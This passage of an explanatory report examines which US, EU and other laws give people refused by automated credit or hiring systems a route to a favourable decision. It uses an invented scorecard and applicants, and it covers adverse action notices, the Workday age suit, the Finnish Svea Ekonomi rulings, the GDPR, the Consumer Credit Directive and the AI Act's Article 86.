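The CFPB justifies the rule mainly by arguing that the regulation should match the wording of the Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critique by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, disputes the CFPB's reading of the Act. It points out that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and that the Supreme Court has allowed claims about unequal effects under similar wording in employment law. Congress also amended the Act several times without rejecting the test. The National Fair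 Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule set aside, and courts can decide for themselves what the Act means.

The Fair Housing Act still allows claims about unequal effects in mortgage lending, but it does not protect against age discrimination. Borrowers who want to challenge unequal effects by age in car loans or credit cards would therefore have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. NCLC considers the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York particularly strong.

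### Age and automated hiring

A hiring lawsuit is a major test of how the law on unequal effects applies to automated decisions. Derek Mobley says that he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and he alleges discrimination based on age, race and disability. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. The court found that he had sufficiently alleged a common policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants".

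Workday says that its tools are not trained to use or identify age, race or disability. Even if this is right, features such as graduation date or length of experience could act as proxies for age, so it matters whether applicants can sue over unequal effects. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that they can under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, according to HR Dive (2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that this protection does not cover job applicants. The judge later allowed claims under California law to proceed as well, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

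The court has not decided whether the software discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its tools scored or screened most of these people, and that employers made the decisions. It also says applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool and from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

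Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the company did not include it. Missing data of this kind is a practical problem for any rule about unequal effects. A company that keeps no record of age may avoid deliberately using it, but nobody can then easily check whether the other features its system uses put older people at a disadvantage.

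Ana could not bring such a claim if an employer's software rejected her for being too young, because the Act protects only people aged 40 or over. American law on age mainly concerns how older people are treated, in hiring as well as in credit.

### The Finnish decisions

Finnish authorities took a stricter view of statistical scoring in a case against Svea Ekonomi, a credit company. In July 2015, the company refused credit to a man who wanted to buy goods online. It had scored him on age, sex, first language and place of residence. He would have passed if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*.

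Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in 2018 that this was direct discrimination on several grounds at once. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, notes that the company had not assessed the man's individual finances. The tribunal prohibited the company from continuing the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable only if it disobeyed. The grounds included his relatively young age, so the ruling protected someone the American age limit of 62 would not have helped.

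Finland's Non-Discrimination Act expressly covers age, and HelpAge International, a charity for older people, notes that under the Act stereotypes cannot justify unequal treatment. But the company in the tribunal's case judged the man by statistics about groups. Ana's lender also looks at her card use, income and payment record, so it could argue that it assessed her individually. She could answer that the assessment was pointless, because no result would have got her the loan.

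The Finnish Data Protection Ombudsman also examined the company's methods. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that the ombudsman did not accept a categorical upper age limit and ordered the company to change how it assessed creditworthiness. Such a limit leaves everyone above it with no recourse, including people with large savings and no debts.

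### Changing the scorecard

A lender that wants to give Ana a way to get the loan could stop using age, give it less weight, or keep it and guarantee her another route to approval. These changes would have different effects on Ben and on the lender.

The highest possible total on this scorecard is 15 points above the pass mark, so a person can lose up to 15 points for things they cannot change and still pass by getting full points on everything else. Ana loses 20 for her age, so she cannot pass whatever else she does. A developer can use the same calculation on any scorecard of this kind to see how heavily a fixed feature can count before it rules someone out.

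| Scorecard | Ben's easiest route | Ana's easiest route | Who gains or loses approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present version, pass mark 100 | Use under 30% of his limit | None until she is 25 | No change |
| No age points, pass mark 80 | Use under 30% of his limit | Use under 30% of her limit | Under-25s with at least 80 points gain |
| Under-25s get 5 age points instead of 0, pass mark 100 | Use under 30% of his limit | Use under 30% of her limit and earn over 40,000 | Under-25s with full marks on everything else gain |
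| No age points, pass mark 95 | Use under 30% of his limit and earn over 40,000 | Use under 30% of her limit and earn over 40,000 | Under-25s with full marks gain, but some older applicants lose |

If the lender gives no points for age and sets the pass mark at 80, nothing changes for applicants aged 25 or over. The lender takes on extra risk only from applicants under 25 with a clean payment record and good results for card use and income.

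Whether the lender would lose money depends on how many of these new borrowers repay. On the earlier figures, it would lose an average of 30 per loan if 90% repaid, but earn 135 if 95% did. It may not know which rate is closer to the truth, because it has not lent to people under 25. It could find out by lending to a limited number of them first.

If the losses were real, the lender might recover them by raising the pass mark. Scores without age rise in steps of 15 for applicants with no recent late payment, so the next useful pass mark is 95. Ben would then need to raise his income as well as paying down his card. Removing age can therefore make recourse harder for people whom the use of age never disadvantaged. The lender could charge higher interest instead, but its other customers would pay for the change.

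If only one lender stopped counting age, it could face a further loss, because many young people refused by its competitors would apply to it, including some who were likely to default. A law that stopped every lender from counting age would reduce this problem, but it would also prevent lenders from using age to help young applicants with short employment records.

Giving under-25s five age points limits the risk more tightly. Ana could get the loan by making both changes, so she would no longer have a fixed prediction, but she would have to do much more than Ben. This is a reasonable compromise if age predicts default and the lender cannot find a better measure, but a poor one if few 23-year-olds can earn over 40,000, because most of them would have recourse in theory but could not use it.

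The lender could also keep the scorecard and offer another way to borrow to anyone who cannot reach the passing score. Ana might qualify for a smaller loan, or for the full amount if someone guaranteed it. Regulation B gives a similar example, in which an older borrower offers a larger deposit. This approach helps people whatever the obstacle is. Cleo would still be 20 points short if the lender stopped using age, because her problem is the late payment, but she might find a guarantor. The lender would need to limit how much it asked for, since many people could not meet a condition that requires rich parents.

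None of these changes deals automatically with proxies for age, such as length of credit history. Removing every feature that age influences could greatly reduce accuracy, as a similar step did in simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues. A lender can instead keep applicants' ages out of the model but use them to test it, by counting how many people in each age group have no recourse. If hardly anyone under 25 can qualify, the lender can look for the feature responsible and reduce its weight.

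## What must a lender or other decision-maker in the United States tell the person?

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must give them the specific main reasons, or tell them that they can ask for them. It does not have to say what the applicant could change, or whether any change would lead to approval. Ana's lender could follow these rules and still leave her working towards a loan she cannot get.

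No general federal rule requires employers to give rejected job applicants reasons, but some states go further. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will give people the right to correct their data and ask for a human review if an employer or lender used software to help decide to refuse them a job or loan.

### The adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and § 1002.9 of Regulation B require creditors to give reasons for refusing credit. A creditor must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. If it refuses credit, it must send an adverse action notice. In the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9* explains how to choose and describe the principal reasons for a refusal.

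The reasons must accurately describe factors that the creditor considered or scored. The creditor may not leave out any principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with creditworthiness, as in the CFPB's example of "age of automobile". The regulation does not specify how many reasons to give, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

A creditor does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. It may list "length of residence", for example, instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess the direction in that case, but with other factors they may guess wrong. In the audit by Cheon and colleagues, the only change to income that would have got one applicant approved was a decrease. A notice listing "income" would have been accurate, but almost anyone would have responded by trying to earn more.

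When a lender automatically refuses an applicant because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy or being a minor, it must disclose that fact. A 17-year-old refused for being a minor cannot change that yet, but will know the reason for the refusal.

None of these rules depends on whether the applicant can change the factor, so a notice can be lawful even if it lists only factors they cannot change. The CFPB's examples include a past bankruptcy, which a person cannot undo, as well as unpaid debts that they could pay off.

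Ana may also find her notice confusing. Creditors have to include a standard statement that federal law prohibits discrimination on grounds that include age. They can choose to add that the Act allows certain credit scoring systems to consider age. Without that addition, Ana would read in the same letter that her age was a reason for the refusal and that age discrimination is illegal.

### Ana's notice

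The CFPB describes two ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a scorecard, and accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. One way is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. For each feature, the lender calculates

shortfall = average points among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark − this applicant's points,

and names the features with the largest shortfalls.

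Suppose applicants at the pass mark on the invented scorecard average 20 points for age, 23 for card use, 22 for income and 35 for payment record. The table shows Ana's shortfalls now and what they would be if she brought her card use below 30% of the limit and raised her income above 40,000.

| Feature | Average at the pass mark | Ana's points now | Shortfall now | Points after both changes | Shortfall after both changes |
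|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 23 | 0 | 23 | 30 | none |
| Age | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Income | 22 | 15 | 7 | 30 | none |
| Payment record | 35 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 95 | 5 |

Ana's notice would list her card use, age and income as the reasons. If she then paid down the card and found better-paid work, she would score 95, the lender would refuse her again, and the second notice would list only her age. Both notices would be accurate, but she wouldn't find out that her age was enough to rule her out until she had made both changes, which might take her a year or more.

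The method cannot reveal this earlier because it measures how far Ana is behind a typical successful applicant on each feature. Whether she has recourse depends on the highest total she could reach. Everyone at the pass mark has the full 20 points for age, because nobody can reach 100 without them. The lender could notice this in the averages, but Ana never sees the averages.

The other method compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, including those the lender refused. Suppose the averages are 16 points for age, 12 for card use, 14 for income and 28 for payment record. Ana is 16 points below average for age, 12 below for card use, and slightly above for income. Her notice would give only two reasons, and if the lender listed them by size of shortfall, age would come first. The lender may choose either method, so two lenders with identical scorecards could lawfully give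 Ana different reasons.

Applicants who do have recourse may also not learn from the notice what it would take to pass. Under the first method, Ben's notice would list card use and income. He could pass by changing his card use alone, but he would not learn that he needs to get it below 30%. If he stopped at 40%, he would have 85 points and receive a second notice with the same two reasons. Cleo's notice would list only her payment record. She would not learn that the lender looks back 24 months, so she could not know that she could pass in a year and a half without doing anything else.

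Both methods assume that each feature adds its own points to the score. In a more complex model, the effect of one feature can depend on several others, so there are no separate points to compare. Lenders often use SHAP or LIME instead, which have the weaknesses that Cheon and colleagues found. The commentary allows various methods but doesn't set one out for complex models.

### Several stages or several lenders

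Many lenders score an application first and then have a loan officer review it. If the lender refuses the application, its stated reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the applicant was refused because of the score, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage but the officer refused them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score covered the same facts. If the score fell in a grey area and the officer then refused the applicant, the reasons must come from both stages.

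This keeps the notice accurate but makes it less useful as a guide. Someone refused because of their score may fix everything on the notice, score high enough on their next attempt, and then be refused by an officer for a reason nobody had mentioned.

An applicant may also apply to several lenders at once, for example through a car dealer. The lenders can share a single notice, which must either tell the applicant about the right to a statement of reasons or give each lender's main reasons and identify which lender gave them. A shared notice that gives reasons could be more useful to Ana than any single lender's notice. If one lender lists her age and another lists only her card use, she knows to pay down the card and reapply to the second lender.

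### Credit scores and reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender to tell the applicant if it based its decision even partly on information that did not come from the applicant or the lender's own files. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit.

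A lender must still give the principal reasons for a refusal in addition to these disclosures. If it refused someone because a credit report showed overdue debts, it must give the overdue debts as the reason, not just say that it used a credit report. Listing the factors that lowered the credit score does not count as giving the reasons for the refusal either, because the lender may have weighed other things as well.

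An applicant may therefore receive two similar lists in one letter: the lender's reasons for its decision, and the key factors behind a credit score that a different company calculated. Someone could improve everything on the second list and still be refused because of their income. People still need to know what affects their credit score, but the Act doesn't require every key factor to be changeable, and nobody has to tell the applicant how much better the score needs to be.

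The Act is more useful for finding mistakes. When a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, so the applicant knows where to look for an error and whom to ask to correct it (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). An applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. If Ana's lender buys her rent history from a reporting company, it must name that company. If she sends in her own bank statements, this disclosure rule does not apply, even though the lender's software could still misread them.

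### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

Regulation B does not exempt lenders whose models are hard to understand. The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing someone, so they may not use an algorithm that is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The regulation's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the list if that item did not reflect the real reason.

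The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The other documents included a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring and another on how companies should investigate disputes about credit reports.

The withdrawal did not change the duty to give reasons, because the Act, the regulation and the official commentary remain in force. The commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, and a lender that cannot tell why its model refused Ana cannot meet that requirement. But without the circulars, lenders no longer have a clear warning about how the CFPB would apply the rule to complex models, and applicants have one less document to cite in a complaint.

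Accurate reasons have also become less useful to people who want to challenge a refusal, because the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in July 2026.

### Bank supervisors in late 2026

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), gave its examiners a framework for assessing how national banks use AI, including in credit decisions. The OCC uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence". It told examiners to consider how each bank uses AI and what could go wrong, rather than treat AI as a separate category of risk.

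Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that the framework is not a binding rule, but that banks usually follow such guidance closely. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. The OCC acknowledges that complex or opaque systems may make outcomes harder to explain, and suggests that banks consider how explainable a system is when they assess its risks.

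This probably matters little for most credit scoring at present. The OCC considers the framework more relevant to generative AI, which produces text or other content, and to AI agents, which carry out tasks. Other models, which would include a scorecard like Ana's or the random forests in the audits, come under the general guidance on model risk that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised in April 2026.

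Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework for not addressing the risk that AI rejects creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

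Regulation B already meets much of the first demand, although guaranteeing reasons would help people who now have to ask for them. The audits would add more, because they could reveal fixed predictions that accurate notices do not disclose.

PYMNTS also reported a Federal Reserve warning that month, linked to Fed governor Michael Barr, that rent and employment records can serve as proxies and lead to unfair lending. Lenders can also use these records to assess people with short credit histories, which might help Ana, who has never missed a payment.

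### Colorado's law

Colorado's new law, SB 189, replaces SB 205, which never took full effect. SB 205 would have required organisations to take steps to prevent discrimination by AI systems. SB 189 mainly requires notice and disclosure, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. It applies when an organisation uses automated decision-making technology to "materially influence" an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them.

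Under Colorado's law, an organisation must tell people clearly that it uses automated decision-making technology. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must give them a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's part in it within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The organisation must also explain how to request more information about the technology and the data it used, and how to correct mistakes or ask for a human review. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account.

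The right to correct data can get someone a loan they should already have had. Suppose the card company raised Ben's limit last month but the lender's file still shows the old one, which puts his card use at 70% when it is really 29%. With the correct figure, he passes. If Ana found the same error in her file, the correction would bring her only to 80.

A human review could help even if all the data are right. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, lists what the law requires of the reviewer:

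- authority to approve, change or override the decision
- training for the review
- attention to the primary evidence, without defaulting to the system's output
- access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors.

These conditions are meant to prevent reviewers from just looking at the score and confirming it. However, organisations have to offer a review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". A lender that handles thousands of small online loans might argue that having a trained person reconsider each refusal would cost too much. If that argument succeeded, the right would be weakest for people who need small loans.

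Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes. Someone whose lender ignores a request for review can complain to the attorney general, but cannot sue under the law to make the lender act.

### How specific Colorado's reasons will be

A decision-maker can describe the technology's role in a decision without giving the reasons for it. A lender could tell Ana that software calculated a score from her age, income, card use and payment record, and that the score led to the refusal. She would not learn from this which features counted against her. Federal law would still entitle her to the principal reasons, but a rejected job applicant would have no similar right.

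The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 that clarify what organisations have to disclose, and published an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, filed a comment on the draft and summarised it in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argues that an applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the applicant learns that the reason was that the file showed four months of relevant experience and the employer required twelve, they can check the four months, ask whether the employer applied its requirement correctly, or question what it inferred from their record.

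Thornhill is concerned with contesting decisions, but the same sentence would also give the applicant most of what they need for recourse, because they would know that they need eight more months of experience. The phrase "employment information" doesn't help them contest the decision or work out what to change.

In the comment, Thornhill also asks the attorney general to separate the factors behind a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. An employer's software might give someone a low score because of a career gap, while the employer rejects everyone with a low score because it has too many applicants to interview. The applicant could challenge either step, but only if they know about both. Thornhill also proposes that reviewers record what they considered at the time, and that people have some protection from avoidable harm while they wait for the result. Colorado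 may not adopt these proposals.

### California's rules

California regulates automated decision-making technology under its Consumer Privacy Act. Both California and Colorado require a conspicuous notice before or when people encounter the technology, but Colorado gives people further rights after a decision goes against them (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

California relies more on letting people opt out before automated technology makes certain important decisions about them. There are exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision. People can also ask a business how it used the technology in their case.

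Opting out does not provide recourse, because it replaces the model instead of giving the person a way to satisfy it. It can still help someone whom the model could never approve. But people have to choose before they know what either the model or a human would decide. An applicant with an unusual career might do better with a human, while another might do worse because the human is prejudiced.

The rules matter less for credit than for jobs or housing, because the Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law covers, including much of what lenders collect when someone applies for a loan.

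### Which provisions come closest to recourse

Neither the federal notice rules nor the Colorado and California rules require an organisation to leave people a way to get a favourable decision, though a few provisions partly have that effect.

A federal rule on incomplete applications comes closest in form to requiring recourse. If a lender cannot decide because an applicant has left out information, it may send a notice that specifies what is missing and sets a deadline. The applicant then learns exactly what to do and by when, which is more than an adverse action notice provides. But supplying the information leads only to a decision, which may be a refusal. The lender may instead reject the application as incomplete without first requesting the information. If it had enough information to decide, however, it cannot cite incompleteness and must give the real reasons.

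A lender that will not lend Ana 10,000 might make a counteroffer of 3,000, which she can accept. The lender can put the counteroffer and its reasons for refusing the larger loan in the same letter. Regulation B does not require lenders to make counteroffers or to keep them open for any particular time.

People can also ask a lender what they might qualify for before they apply. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may answer with the amount, the interest rate and the steps for applying without treating the request as an application. If the lender says it would refuse them, it must follow the rules on adverse action notices. This protects people from being refused informally without reasons, but it may discourage cautious lenders from answering plainly.

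Colorado's human review is the most promising provision for Ana, because a reviewer can approve someone the scorecard never would. Federal law may also help her at that stage, because it allows a scorecard to count her youth itself against her but doesn't allow a person deciding by judgement to do so. A reviewer who really reconsidered her application would therefore have to focus on her card balance, income and clean payment record.

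The reviewer might still refuse her because she uses 70% of her credit limit, which is also why the lender refused Ben. But she could change that. If she paid the card down and the lender agreed to review her case again, she might get the loan at 23. The scorecard would still reject her again first, though, and no rule would require the reviewer to approve her, so the outcome would depend on the reviewer's judgement.

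A small addition to the federal rules would prevent the worst result for applicants like Ana. It would require a lender to check, before sending a notice, whether the applicant would pass after improving every listed factor they can change, and to tell them if they would not. This check takes one sum for a scorecard like Ana's, but for a complex model it could take a full audit of the applicant's possible changes.

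## What do European and other laws require?

When software refuses someone credit, European Union law generally lets them ask for an explanation, put their case to a human and contest the refusal. The lender does not have to tell them what they could change, or guarantee that any change would get them the loan. South Korean law goes further in one respect by letting people submit favourable information to the company that scores them.

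Three EU laws contain a right to an explanation. They overlap, and which one an applicant can use depends mainly on what the decision is about and how much of it was automated.

| Law | When the right applies | What the person can get | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 15 and 22 | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation of how the decision used their data, and usually human intervention and a way to contest it | 25 May 2018 |
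| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A lender uses any automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but probably of little use before December 2027 |

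### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU data protection authorities have read this as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not object. The authorities also said that Article 22 still applies when a human approves every score without thinking about it.

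Three exceptions allow an organisation to leave a decision to software: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 is stricter about some kinds of data, including ethnicity and health. Software may use these to make a decision only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. The restriction doesn't cover age or sex, so it would not stop Ana's lender from taking points off for her age. She would have to rely on discrimination law, as the applicant in the Finnish case did.

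Often one company calculates a credit score and another decides whether to lend. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. According to Rijo, the court held that the score itself can be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the lender could have told applicants that its own staff made the decision and that it did not know how the bureau calculated the score, while the bureau could have told them that it had not decided anything.

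### A refusal over ten euros a month

A later case from Austria, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her a poor risk. When CK asked how the agency had scored her, it told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

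An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. The agency gave her nothing more, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already done what it had to. CK went to court again, and the court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
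- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to supply scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. It must do this even if its system is complicated. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

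So what counts as a good explanation depends partly on the model. Ana could understand her lender's whole scorecard, which has four lines and needs only addition. But she would learn nothing useful from the rules of a random forest with hundreds of decision trees, even if the lender printed them all.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets entitled it to withhold further details. The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must consider each case separately.

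An Austrian court applied this guidance in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation, according to Rijo.

The ruling on trade secrets could indirectly help with recourse. A regulator that receives a lender's full model could test whether a particular applicant has any route to approval, which the applicant could not do alone. But under the judgment, the regulator's task is to decide how much to disclose, and it does not have to run such a test.

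### A counterfactual need not be useful advice

The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could accept a simpler explanation, stating how far the outcome would have changed if the person's data had been different. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court said this "could in particular be appropriate".

Such a statement is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. But the Court did not say that the person should be able to change the data that is varied, which could include a date of birth or a default from ten years ago, since both are personal data. Ana's lender could write, "We would have approved you if you had been 25 and had used less than 30% of your card limit." That sentence is true, short and easy to understand, and it seems to be what the Court had in mind, but Ana still could not get the loan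 before her 25th birthday.

The lender might get away with telling her even less, such as only that being 25 would have added 20 points to her score without changing the result. She would learn that the lender counts age but might conclude that hers had made no difference, when it rules her out.

The Court had good reason not to limit explanations to what people can change. It held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. To do that, Ana most needs to know how her age affected the decision.

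Ben would be luckier, because the natural counterfactual for him is also good advice. He would have got the loan if he had used less than 30% of his credit limit. But this only describes how the lender would have treated him on the day it refused him. If the lender raised its pass mark while he was paying off the card, the judgment would not oblige it to approve him on the old terms.

The GDPR is more useful in practice when the data are wrong. People can get a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected without knowing anything about the model.

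### Consumer credit since November 2026

The newest of the three rights is in Article 18 of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). According to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, member states had until November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and it applies from 20 November 2026.

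The right applies whenever an assessment of whether a consumer can repay "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". According to the blog, the legal scholar Łukasz Górski points out that this condition is easier to meet than the GDPR's requirement that the decision be solely automated. Suppose a loan officer at Ana's lender looks at every score and occasionally overrules one. The lender could argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover its decisions, but the Directive would still apply because the lender used software to produce the score.

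Under the Directive, applicants can request human intervention. This lets them get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. It also lets them give the lender their views and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay and, where relevant, refer them to a debt advice service. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also say so and explain the applicant's right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. It does not have to include its reasons in that first message, so an applicant who doesn't ask for them may never learn them.

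For Ana, the review is more useful than the explanation, because a reviewer could approve her when the scorecard would not. Under the Directive, the lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. In the earlier invented example, 90% of applicants under 25 would repay. Most people would call that likely, but the lender would lose money because it needed about 91% to break even. A reviewer could therefore lawfully approve Ana at that rate, but the lender would have a commercial reason to tell its reviewers not to.

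The Directive also does not specify whether a reviewer must consider what an applicant has done since the refusal. If Ben paid down his card and then asked for a review, the lender might tell him to submit a new application instead. That would be reasonable if a new application were quick and free, but not if it meant another long wait.

Article 18 also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. They may not use data from social networks or special categories of data such as health data, and they may not rely exclusively on credit history. The last rule would do little for Cleo, because the lender also looked at her income and card use, even though her late payment is the only thing keeping her from the pass mark.

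Ana could argue that age is not a financial circumstance. Her lender might answer that age helps it interpret her income, since people early in their careers change jobs more often. She could also cite Article 6 of the Directive, which prohibits discrimination in consumer credit on the grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age. But lenders may offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them, and the article does not specify whether a higher default rate among young borrowers is enough. A court ruling that it is not enough would help Ana more than any right to an explanation, because her lender would have to change the scorecard.

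### Does the AI Act's right apply yet?

The AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an official online version of the text. This applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including software for recruitment, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

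It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Austrian social affairs ministry gave a start date of 2 August 2026 in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025). Amendments to the Act published in July 2026 postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows that the amendments left the Act's general start date of August 2026 in place.

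The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. It does not set a new date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on the wording of the Act that article has applied since 2 August 2026.

Even so, few people may be able to rely on Article 86 before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. An employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, so the employer's software only has to be on that list.

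Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was already in use or on the market before the Chapter III rules begin to apply, the Act applies to the organisations that operate it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The natural reading is that the date is 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. An employer that bought CV-screening software in 2026 could then refuse to explain a rejection today, and could still refuse in 2029 if the software's design had not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

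The Article 86 right to an explanation also applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a federation of European consumer organisations, accepts that Article 86 does not apply where a person can get an explanation under the GDPR. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all. That is probably right for most consumer loans, now that the Consumer Credit Directive covers decisions made only partly by software. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, similarly argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR.

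Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would still matter in hiring. Suppose a recruiter reads a ranking produced by software and then rejects everyone below tenth place. If the recruiter gives the ranking real thought, the decision is not solely automated, and the applicants may have no right to an explanation under Article 22 of the GDPR. They could still have one under Article 86. A rejected applicant might learn that the software ranked them fortieth, mainly because they had four months of relevant experience, but the employer would not have to say how much experience would have been enough.

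BEUC wants the European Commission to publish guidelines requiring explanations to be "meaningful, actionable, and linked to enforcement". By "actionable", BEUC means that consumers can use the explanation to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain to a regulator. Research on recourse uses the word for what people can change about themselves. An explanation that revealed Ana's age as the obstacle could therefore be actionable in BEUC's sense, even though she can't change her age.

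BEUC also proposes that organisations explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which would reach people who do not know they can ask. Under the proposal, organisations that refuse to explain would have to give reasons within a short deadline.

### What regulators have punished

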